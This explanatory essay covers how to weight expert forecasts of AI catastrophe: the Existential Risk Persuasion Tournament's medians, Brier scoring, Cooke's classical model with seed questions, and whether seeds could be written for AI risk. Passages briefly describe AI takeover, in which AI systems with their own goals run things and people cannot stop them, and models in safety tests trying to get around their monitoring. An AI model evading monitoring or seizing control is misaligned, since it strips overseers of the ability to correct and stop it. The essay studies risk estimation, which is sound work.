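# Weighting expert opinion on AI risk when the answers will come too late

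## Why can't experts on AI risk be weighted by their record alone?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, thinks it is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites both estimates. Governments and AI companies have to act on some view of the risk, but they can't easily use the usual method of giving more weight to experts who have been right before. Hardly any of the questions that matter will have answers before the decisions are due, and a few can never be answered.

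### The disagreement in numbers

The most careful measurement of the split comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and similar subjects, and 89 superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172 questions. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, counts 59, presumably because he treats a question with several target dates as one.

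The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams and asked everyone to revise their forecasts. In the third stage they merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and in the fourth each team read other teams' forecasts and updated again. Participants wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words, and teammates voted on who should get cash prizes for the most useful contributions. Forecasts for 2100 couldn't be scored in time to pay people for accuracy, so the organisers rewarded long-run forecasts with a form of peer scoring, paying people for predicting what other participants would answer.

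For the tournament, an AI catastrophe meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a human population below 5,000. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median answers of the 88 superforecasters and roughly 30 AI experts who took on these questions:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
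| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters', and their probability of extinction from AI is eight times as high. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other in four months of argument. The two groups gave almost the same probability, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid strikes, so the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, pointed to this result in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters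 and experts think about existential risks*. Unlike AI, asteroid strikes have a long history from which forecasters can estimate a rate.

Neither median comes from a representative sample of its group. According to a passage of the full report, quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That could have raised the experts' median. Karger thinks the most worried experts may have stayed away because they were too busy working on the problem, which would have lowered it. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters' median may be too high for superforecasters in general.

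### What a record consists of

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a deadline, such as a 70% chance that a certain treaty enters into force by June. The question resolves when its answer becomes known, and anyone can then compare the forecast with the outcome. A single forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Over many forecasts, forecasters are well calibrated if the events they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

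The Brier score captures both virtues in one number. Write the probability as a number between 0 and 1, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over all the questions. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, on four questions:

| Outcome | Ana | Squared error | Ben | Squared error |
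|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 70% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Happened | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Did not happen | 30% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Did not happen | 10% | 0.01 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | 0.05 | | 0.15 |

(Some studies use Brier's original formula, which also adds the squared error on the event's not happening. For yes-or-no questions that doubles every score.)

Squaring the error rewards honest forecasts. Suppose Ana believes that the chance of an event is p and states q. Her expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q equals p, so she does best by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

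Suppose Ana says 20% and Ben says 60% on a fifth question. Equal weighting gives 40%. Performance weighting multiplies each forecast by a weight based on past accuracy, with the weights adding up to 1. One simple scheme makes the weights inversely proportional to Brier scores. Ana's score is a third of Ben's, so she gets a weight of 0.75 and Ben gets 0.25. The combined forecast is then 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%.

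When questions resolve quickly, there is a strong case for giving more weight to people with accurate records. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament on geopolitical questions, which a team called the Good Judgment Project won. The project's best methods for combining forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts, and they beat the simple average of a control group by 60%, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Weighting doesn't explain all of that margin, because the project also trained its forecasters in probability, had them work in teams, and put the top 2% of the first year into elite teams.

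Most of the Good Judgment Project's questions also concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains. The question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 meets neither condition.

The choice of weights matters a good deal for AI. If the two groups' medians for catastrophe by 2100 are weighted equally, the average is 7.1%. Giving the superforecasters three times the experts' weight lowers it to 4.6%, and reversing those weights raises it to 9.5%. Clancy studied whether the benefits of faster science outweigh the added danger from new technology, and many of his results depend on which group's forecasts he uses.

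### Why the questions do not resolve in time

The most obvious obstacle is how long some questions take to resolve. A participant who was 40 during the tournament would be 118 when the questions about 2100 closed. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Short-run questions can be scored strictly but may have little to do with the long-run danger, while clearly relevant questions may take decades to settle.

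Forecasts of extinction pose a further problem, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. In the formula for Ana's expected penalty, the term p(1 − q)² covers the case where the event occurs. Without that term, only (1 − p)q² remains, which is smallest when q is zero. The rule that rewards honest forecasts about elections would therefore reward Ana for saying that extinction is impossible, whatever she believes.

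Many of the questions that policymakers most want answered are conditional. Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about its plans after the tournament, recommends asking how likely an outcome is if society takes one policy path or another. Those are the right questions for a decision, but society takes only one path. If a government licenses the training of powerful AI systems and no catastrophe follows, nobody can ever score the forecasts for a world without licences. An expert whose warning leads to a successful fix therefore ends up with the same record as one who raised a false alarm.

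Loose wording can also spoil a question, since two people may watch the same events and still disagree about whether the forecast came true. Karger's team found that earlier writing on AI risk used definitions ranging from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. The team spent about six months on definitions, and the one for an AI-caused existential catastrophe took three pages. Even that much care may not be enough for some ideas. One tournament question on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board, depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The answer should be clear, but it will partly reflect Bostrom's opinion.

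Some events are so rare that even knowing the outcome in time doesn't settle whose forecast was better. Karger's example is a set of events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance. Almost certainly none of them happens, so the person who said 1% looks much like the person who said one in a million. Their Brier scores are also nearly the same. When the event doesn't occur, the first person's penalty is 0.0001 and the second's is practically zero. On an ordinary question where the event doesn't happen, moving a forecast from 30% to 31% adds about 60 times that difference to the penalty.

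### What quiet years can show

Each year without a disaster counts only slightly against the people who worry. In a later study, the institute brought together one group with a median forecast of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and another with a median of 0.12%. Spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, the 20% comes to about 0.26 percentage points a year, or 1.8% over seven years. The worried group should therefore have put the probability of seven years without a catastrophe at about 98%, and the sceptics should have put it at 99.99%.

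Evidence favours one group's view over another's by the ratio of the probabilities the two groups gave it, here 99.99 to 98, or about 1.02. An observer who began with even odds between the groups should end up at roughly 50.5 to 49.5 in favour of the sceptics. If all 77 years pass without a catastrophe, the ratio will reach only 99.88 to 80, and the same observer should end up at about 56 to 44. A catastrophe would be far stronger evidence, favouring the worried group by more than 160 to 1, but it would come too late to help anyone decide how to prevent one.

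The sum assumes an even spread, and people who expect danger soon make a sharper prediction. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and had recently joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records the warning and his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own run things and people who want to stop them cannot. Christiano puts the chance at about 10% for the next year, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), and near 50% over three years if the AI labs take no proactive steps, according to *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

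Events can soon count for or against a forecast like that. An observer who started at even odds between Christiano and a firm sceptic would favour the sceptic by about 53 to 47 after one quiet year, and by 67 to 33 after three. The three-year shift is much larger than the shift after seven years in the earlier example.

But the three-year forecast is conditional. If the labs take serious precautions and nothing bad happens, Christiano's 50% can't be scored, because its condition wasn't met. Three years without a disaster would also be little evidence about the accuracy of experts who place the danger in the 2040s. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, there could be an AI within a year powerful enough to overthrow the government. That forecast could come true without a disaster, but it is hard to see how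 anyone could establish that an AI had this power unless the AI tried to overthrow the government.

### Decisions that cannot wait

Meanwhile, governments and AI companies have to make decisions. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A week later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend). The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace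 the Frontier, Part 2'* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Whether six weeks is too much caution or far too little depends in part on how large the risk is. A measure that cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by a tenth would remove 1.2 percentage points of risk by 2100 on the AI experts' median estimate, but only about 0.2 on the superforecasters'. A government could reasonably pay for the larger reduction but not the smaller one. It cannot wait to find out which group is right, because the tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, more than two years after Guterres's deadline, and the ones about 2100 will still be open then.

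Anyone who wants to weight the experts now must therefore measure something else about them, such as their accuracy on test questions with known answers or on forecasts that come due within a few years, their skill at predicting other forecasters' answers, or the quality of their reasoning. Each of these is a proxy for accuracy on the target question, the one the decision depends on. Using any proxy assumes transfer, meaning that people who do better on the proxy also tend to do better on the target question. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI or to distant dates. In the tournament's first resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-term accuracy and either view of the long-term risk.

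Weighting experts by their record can make the combined forecast worse if the record doesn't carry over to AI risk. Suppose Ana's better record doesn't carry over to AI catastrophe, and that on this question she and Ben make independent errors of the same typical size. Averaging them equally cuts the variance of the error to 50% of what either has alone, while weighting them 0.75 and 0.25 cuts it only to 62.5%. The harm is greater if the proxy favours one camp for reasons unrelated to the truth, because the combined number then moves towards that camp, and adding more forecasters will not correct this. Testing directly whether skill transfers would require the missing answers, so the evidence has to come from questions that resemble the target as closely as possible and still resolve.

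## How do seed questions turn into weights, and do the weights help?

The best-known way to weight experts before the target questions resolve is to test them on other questions from the same field, called seed questions. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed this method in the late 1980s. It is called the classical model because it borrows its main score from classical statistics. The organiser asks the seed questions alongside the target questions. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the organiser does or soon will. Each expert's performance on the seed questions determines their weight on the target questions. Nuclear regulators, the World Health Organization and volcano observatories have all used the method, and by 2018 organisers had applied it to more than a hundred panels.

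### From three percentiles to a weight

Nearly every question in the classical model asks for a quantity. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a panel on food-borne illness, where experts were asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The answer was 200. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the answer. In the expert's opinion, the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first number, a 50% chance of being below the second, and a 5% chance of being above the third.

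These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert's percentiles are right, then over many seeds about 5% of the true answers should land in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins, and 5% in the highest. The organiser counts where they did land. Write the expected shares as p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and the observed shares over N seeds as s. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, measure the gap between them with

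I(s|p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

which is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. For an expert whose percentiles are right, 2N × I(s|p) roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, provided there are many seeds and they are independent. The expert's score is the p-value:

statistical accuracy = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s|p))

This is the chance that someone with correct percentiles would do at least this badly through bad luck. It measures calibration, and higher is better.

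An expert could score well here by giving very wide ranges, much like the forecaster who says 30% every morning. A second score, called information, therefore rewards narrow ones. For each seed the organiser takes the smallest range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at both ends. If the expert's four bins take up fractions r₁ to r₄ of that range, then

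information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

averaged over the seeds. On a question about a percentage, where the range can simply run from 0 to 100, the answers 30, 50 and 70 earn 0.55. The tighter answers 40, 50 and 60 earn 1.15.

The weight is the product of the two scores, unless the expert's accuracy falls below a cutoff α:

w = statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy ≥ α; otherwise w = 0

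The organiser divides the weights by their sum and uses them to average the experts' probability distributions. To choose α, the organiser tries each expert's accuracy as the value and keeps the one that gives the combined distributions the highest product score on the seed questions.

The cutoff is there to keep experts honest. With it, experts who answer a great many seeds get the highest expected weight only by reporting what they believe. The Brier score has this property on every question, but Colson and Cooke (2017) explain in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* why Cooke didn't use it. Someone who says 50% before each toss of an unfamiliar coin gets the same Brier score whether it lands heads 50 times in 100 or all 100 times. The classical model would detect the difference because it compares a whole set of answers with the observed frequencies,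 but its guarantee of honesty is weaker on a short test. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) recounts critics' objections to this weakness and to how much the weights depend on the choice of seeds.

### An example with ten seeds

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third expert, Carla, answer ten seeds. One true answer falls below Ana's 5th percentile, four fall in each of the middle bins, and one falls above the 95th percentile. Then

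I(s|p) = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044

Multiplying the unrounded figure by 20 gives 0.89, which has a p-value of 0.83. Carla is badly overconfident. Her ranges should have contained nine of the ten answers, but eight fell outside them. Her counts of 4, 1, 1 and 4 give a gap of 1.36, a test statistic of 27.3 and a p-value of about 0.000005.

| Expert | Answers in each bin | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Weight |
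|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Carla | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 | 2.00 | 0.00001 | 0.001% |

Ben's narrower ranges make up for a lower accuracy score, but Carla's can't. Carla would need an information score of almost 90,000 to match Ana. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) reports information scores from 0.25 to 3.81 among 322 experts in older studies. Even with no cutoff, then, accuracy determines most of the weights.

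Ana's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten seeds, because a perfect 1 would require half an answer to fall in a bin. It takes 20 seeds to make a 1 possible. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers except on four questions, where one expert's median was exactly the true value. The model counts an exact hit as falling in the lower of the two middle bins, so the expert with the four perfect medians got Ben's pattern and scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores that are both above 0.05. That is sensible, but the weights are proportional to the scores, so these differences still affect how much each expert counts.

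### What the tests of the method found

Most experts do badly on seed questions, even when they are established specialists answering questions about their own fields. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that in 33 studies between 2006 and March 2015, only 87 of 320 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Averaging their judgments helps a lot, because experts who are overconfident in different places produce a wide combined range. The lowest score for any equally weighted combination in the 33 studies was 0.04. Performance weighting therefore has to improve on an equally weighted average that is already much better than the typical expert.

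Colson and Cooke (2017) found that performance weighting had a higher product score than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies when both were scored on the seeds that set the weights. But a method that picks the experts who did best on ten questions will naturally look good on those ten. For a fairer test, they set the weights with 80% of a study's seeds, scored the combination on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split of that size. Performance weighting then scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Its typical advantage fell from 3.4 times the product score of equal weighting on the original seeds to 1.4 times on held-out seeds.

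By 2020 the collection had grown to 49 studies, and performance weighting won on held-out seed questions in 42 of them. It won because its ranges were narrower, even though its average statistical accuracy on those questions was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weighting, as Cooke and colleagues report. They consider this a modest loss, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5 and the gain in information was large. In the 33 earlier studies the information score about doubled, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90% range. That trade may suit an engineer sizing a pipe, but someone guarding against a catastrophe has less reason to accept it, because the outcomes that a narrower range leaves out are the ones that matter most.

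Critics are largely responsible for the fairer test, which checks the weights on questions that weren't used to set them. In 2008, Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the others and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng used the same procedure on 28 studies and found a significant advantage, though smaller than when the weights were tested on the seeds used to set them. The advantage was no longer significant when they extended the analysis to 40 studies.

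Cooke replies that removing one seed at a time is unfair to performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they get equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed to use as the test, the remaining tosses contain an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight and the combination gives tails only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the opposite effect. The expert who gave the removed result the lower probability always gets more weight, and over ten tosses this cuts the likelihood of the results to about 1% of what it would be with equal weights.

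The bias is real, but it matters most when the experts are evenly matched, as in the example. If one expert were far ahead, a single seed would hardly change the weights. Colson and Cooke also report large differences between Lin and Cheng's scores and those from the standard software. The bias and these differences are both reasons to trust the null result less, but they don't make it evidence for the method.

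Justin Eggstaff and two colleagues ran the most exhaustive test, using every possible way of dividing the seed questions into one set to calculate the weights and another to test them. Ten seeds allow 1,022 such divisions. Performance weighting beat equal weighting overall in 45 of 62 studies. Its median was closer to the true answer than the equally weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions, although those predictions reuse the same experts and seeds many times. Cooke or his co-authors ran most of the other favourable tests, but the data are public, so anyone can repeat the tests.

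In a 2020 paper, Cooke and colleagues tested an assumption behind equal weighting, that differences in experts' scores are mostly luck. If so, it shouldn't matter who gave which answer. For each of the 49 studies, they made 1,000 scrambled panels by randomly dealing out the real answers to each seed question among imaginary experts. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the scrambled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. They estimated that luck might be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

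This is good evidence that some experts in a panel are consistently better than others on its seed questions, but it doesn't show that they will be better on the target questions. Experts who were tired all afternoon, or who misjudged one feature that all the seeds shared, would also do consistently badly, and scrambling would break up that pattern just as it breaks up real differences in skill.

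The weights in any one study can also be very unstable. In a 2018 panel on ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seeds. Eight of the experts received some weight under at least one of the 560 possible choices of 13 seeds. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the cross-validation supports performance weighting as a method, but not the particular weights from a study. A government that commissions a single panel on AI risk would be relying on that panel's particular weights.

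### Why seeds stand in for the targets

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how well seeds predict other seeds. Decision makers need to know how well seeds predict targets, and there is hardly any data on that. Organisers turn to experts because nobody can measure the target, so they rarely find out the answer later. According to Colson and Cooke's review, the targets were later observed in only two of the 45 studies up to 2006 and in none of the 33 that followed.

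One of the two was a study of office rents for a Dutch investment firm. The seeds were 16 quarterly rent indices for Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht, and the targets included rents for the firm's own buildings. One of the five experts, a portfolio manager, received all the weight. A year later the organisers collected the actual rents. Cooke and Goossens list 31 known answers for this panel, apparently the 16 indices and 15 of the observed rents. On those 31 answers, the performance-weighted combination has a statistical accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.005 for equal weighting. This result is encouraging, but the targets were very similar to the seeds and their answers were known within a year.

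Transfer clearly fails for general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice. Scores on these questions don't predict how well experts do on quantities from their own field, and experts are no better than other people at answering them. So being good at putting ranges around unknown numbers isn't a single skill that any quiz will measure. Cooke and Goossens leave it to whoever commissions a study to judge whether an expert who was confidently wrong on its seed questions should have as much influence on its target questions as one who was right.

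### What makes a seed representative

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by subject and timing. The best are on the same subject as the target question and have answers that are not yet known. If the target is the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030, a good seed is the share in recent years, which an official report will publish next month. Unpublished past figures on the same subject are acceptable, as are forecasts on a neighbouring subject. Past figures on a neighbouring subject are the last resort, though sometimes nothing else exists. For example, a panel on a parasite that had newly infected one oyster species had to use seeds about the same parasite in another species and a related parasite in the same species.

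Seeds should also take exactly the same form as the targets, according to Hanea and Nane, who cite studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging how two quantities vary together. They want seeds that, like the targets, make experts combine several sources of uncertainty rather than test their memory. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds, but Hanea and Nane would use at least 15 in a workshop of a day or more.

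A study of the Great Lakes shows how much target questions can differ from seed questions. It aimed to estimate what species brought in by ships had cost the region since the St. Lawrence Seaway opened the lakes to ocean traffic. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about quantities in 2006, such as the weight of fish landed commercially and the number of days people spent fishing for sport. US agencies later published the answers. The 41 target questions covered the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been in both years if the seaway had never opened.

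Nobody can observe a world without the seaway. But the seeds and targets concern the same fish and the same anglers, so someone who understands the present catch can plausibly reason about a different one. The experts' scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45, and only two of the nine experts received any weight. Colson and Cooke report that the weighted and unweighted medians were similar, while the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average. Some questions asked about the real lakes in 2025. That year has now passed, so if the agencies publish matching figures, this could become a rare study with checkable targets.

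A related panel considered what would happen if Asian carp invaded Lake Erie. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* lists its 15 seed questions. Most were about the amount of various fish in the lake in 2011 and what they ate, and one was about how many kilograms of Asian carp would be caught in two stretches of a nearby waterway in 2012. An invasion had not happened, but its effects would depend on how much food there is and what else eats it, both of which biologists measure.

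In the carp panel, one expert with a statistical accuracy of 0.76 got all the weight, and experts with 0.67 and 0.62 got none. Two of the excluded experts had slightly higher product scores than the winner but fell below the accuracy cutoff. Removing any single seed left the same expert with all the weight, so this result was far more stable than the one for the ice sheets. But given Hanea and Nane's warning, the difference between 0.76 and 0.67 may not be large enough to justify giving one expert all the weight.

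Volcanologists have used the classical model more persistently than almost anyone, including during the long eruption on Montserrat, where it helped officials make decisions from 1995 to 2018. A long eruption also gives organisers repeated chances to see how well the experts perform. Results in other fields have been mixed. The table gives held-out results that Colson and Cooke report for five panels with distant or rare targets. A ratio above 1 means that performance weighting beat equal weighting, and the best expert is the one with the highest product score.

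| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Best expert's statistical accuracy | Ratio on held-out seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tristan da Cunha volcano | 18 | 17 | 0.99 | 2.57 |
| Asian carp in Lake Erie | 11 | 15 | 0.53 | 2.02 |
| Invasive species in the Great Lakes | 9 | 13 | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| Ice sheets and sea level (earlier panel) | 10 | 11 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei volcanoes | 14 | 16 | 0.23 | 0.84 |

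Weighting helped a great deal in two panels, made almost no difference in one, and did some harm in the other two. The quality of the best expert fits these results better than the subject does. The two volcano panels are at opposite ends of the table, while across all 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found a typical ratio of 2.1 when the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5, and 1.2 when it was below. The weights are useful when the panel includes a good expert, and the organiser can't know whether it does before running the seeds.

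Experts with low or zero weights can still affect the combined result. In the earlier ice-sheet panel, only two of the ten experts received any weight in the best combination. When Hanea and Nane removed one of the other eight, the combination's accuracy fell from 0.7 to 0.3, because that expert's answers had helped to set the range over which the model spreads everyone's probabilities.

### Could anyone write seeds for AI risk?

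It would be easy to write seed questions about AI, but much harder to say which answers should give someone more influence over an estimate of catastrophe. An organiser could ask how much computing power the largest data centres will have next spring, how much money companies will report losing to AI-assisted fraud this year, or in what share of safety tests an unreleased model will try to get around its monitoring. AI companies hold many unpublished test results that would make good seeds shortly before publication, as long as nobody on the panel works for the company concerned.

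The carp panel's seed questions were one or two steps away from its target, but for AI the gap is wider. Lohn (2026) observes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that there is, fortunately, little empirical evidence for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe. Two experts could agree on every measurable quantity for the next two years and still differ eightfold on the probability of extinction, because they disagree about what happens when AI systems are much more capable than today's. One thinks the misbehaviour seen in tests will grow until nobody can stop it, while the other thinks engineers will fix it. No seed question about current systems tests which of them is right. Cooke and Goossens say that a problem suits expert judgement only if relevant theories and measurements exist, as animal tests do for the toxicity of a chemical in humans. It is debatable whether tests of today's models are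 relevant to future ones in the same way.

Human choices make this worse. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists 49 studies that used the classical model, including one in which 16 experts on political violence answered 21 seed questions. That panel's best expert ranked near the bottom among the best experts from all 49. The large number of seed questions made the test stricter, which may partly explain the low rank. But AI risk also depends heavily on what companies, governments and criminals decide to do, so an AI panel might well have no outstanding expert.

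AI also changes quickly. Walleye in Lake Erie eat much the same things from one year to the next, so a seed about 2011 can still test an expert's grasp of the lake some years later. A seed about the best AI model of 2026 may mostly favour people who follow the news closely, and it will be out of date within a year or two. Organisers would have to keep writing new seeds and retesting the panel.

Many AI measurements rise and fall together, which weakens the test further. An expert who underestimates the general pace of progress may be too low on all ten seeds at once. The formula would treat this as ten separate failures when it is closer to one, and it would give a very high score to an expert who happened to guess the pace correctly. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* proposes a correction that replaces the number of seeds with a smaller effective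 number. This makes the scores fairer but gives the organiser less information about which experts are good.

Format is also a problem, because experts answer the classical model's seed questions with percentiles, while "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" has a yes-or-no answer. Cooke designed a version for yes-or-no events, but Hanea and Nane note that hardly anyone has used it, that the standard software doesn't include it, and that it needs many more seeds. They also rule out mixing the two types of question in one study.

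By a rough calculation, it would take about 100 seed questions on rare events to tell two forecasters apart with some confidence. Suppose one gives each event a 3% chance and the other gives 0.38%, the two groups' medians for extinction in the tournament. If the events are independent and the first forecaster is right, there is about a 5% chance that none of the 100 happens. If the second is right, the chance is 68%. The largest panels in the table had only 17 seed questions.

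Asking for a quantity instead doesn't solve this. An organiser might ask for three percentiles of the number of people AI will kill by 2100. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 2% chance and someone who gives it 0.1% could give the same three answers, because the catastrophe lies beyond the 95th percentile for both. The part of the distribution above the 95th percentile matters most for AI risk, but the experts don't supply it. The model fills it in by convention, spreading the last 5% of probability evenly up to a limit just past the highest answer anyone gave.

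A better option is to break the risk into steps and ask experts for percentiles on the steps with measurable quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) lays out a scheme of this kind, in which experts estimate how each level of AI capability, as measured by some indicator, would change each parameter of a risk model. Seed questions in the same format are conceivable for those parameters. For example, experts could predict how much a language model speeds up a novice hacker in a trial that hasn't reported yet, which would be a fair test of someone estimating the same effect for a stronger model.

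### What recent AI risk studies did instead

No AI risk elicitation published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have weighted its experts by their answers to seed questions. The 2025 methodology comes close in one respect, because its experts do simple calibration exercises before they start. But the exercises are practice for people who aren't used to stating probabilities, and the methodology doesn't base any weights on them. The experts also get advice on forecasting beforehand. They then follow a four-step procedure called IDEA, in which they investigate a question, discuss it, estimate again and have their answers combined. Forecasting specialists question their reasoning during the discussion.

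Lorenz and Fritz (2026) come closest to a seed test. They replace human experts with language models playing various specialists. The models estimate risks from AI-assisted cyberattacks, exchange reasons and revise their estimates. Nobody can observe the quantities of interest, so Lorenz and Fritz check the method in other ways, including whether the models' estimates are calibrated on related quantities with known answers. They use those answers to judge whether to trust the procedure as a whole, while Cooke's method would also use them to weight each participant.

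*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of different language models answering exam questions from a range of academic subjects, though not questions about AI risk. With five seed questions per subject, Cooke's weights led to 85.85% correct answers, compared with 86.52% for another scheme called global weighting. With 50 per subject, Cooke's weights did better, with 87.42% against 86.78% for global weighting. Language models can easily answer 50 seed questions per subject, but that is far more than a human panel would sit through.

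The large surveys of human experts work differently. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth wave of LEAP, a continuing survey; this wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts forecast AI-caused harm, financial losses from cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models, in some cases under particular scenarios of AI progress. Losses from cybercrime would make a natural seed question, since somebody will add them up. Questions like these can build a record of the experts' accuracy, but only as they come due.

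Cost partly explains the lack of seed tests. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists the expense of formal elicitation, the shortage of experts and the lack of people who know both AI development and the fields where it might do harm. It also calls calibration against known answers a key unresolved challenge. A panel that already holds calibration exercises could start cheaply by replacing general questions with 15 or more seeds from the field, keeping the answers and publishing weighted and unweighted results together.

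If one or two experts did well and kept their weight when individual seeds were removed, there would be a case for giving them more weight on quantities close to those seeds, such as how much AI helps an attacker. If everyone did very badly, the formula could still give all the weight to the least bad expert, and Hanea and Nane think equal weighting is much better in that case. There may be no relevant seeds for the probability of extinction itself. Cooke and Goossens would then abandon performance weights for a more modest aim, such as reporting the spread of expert opinion.

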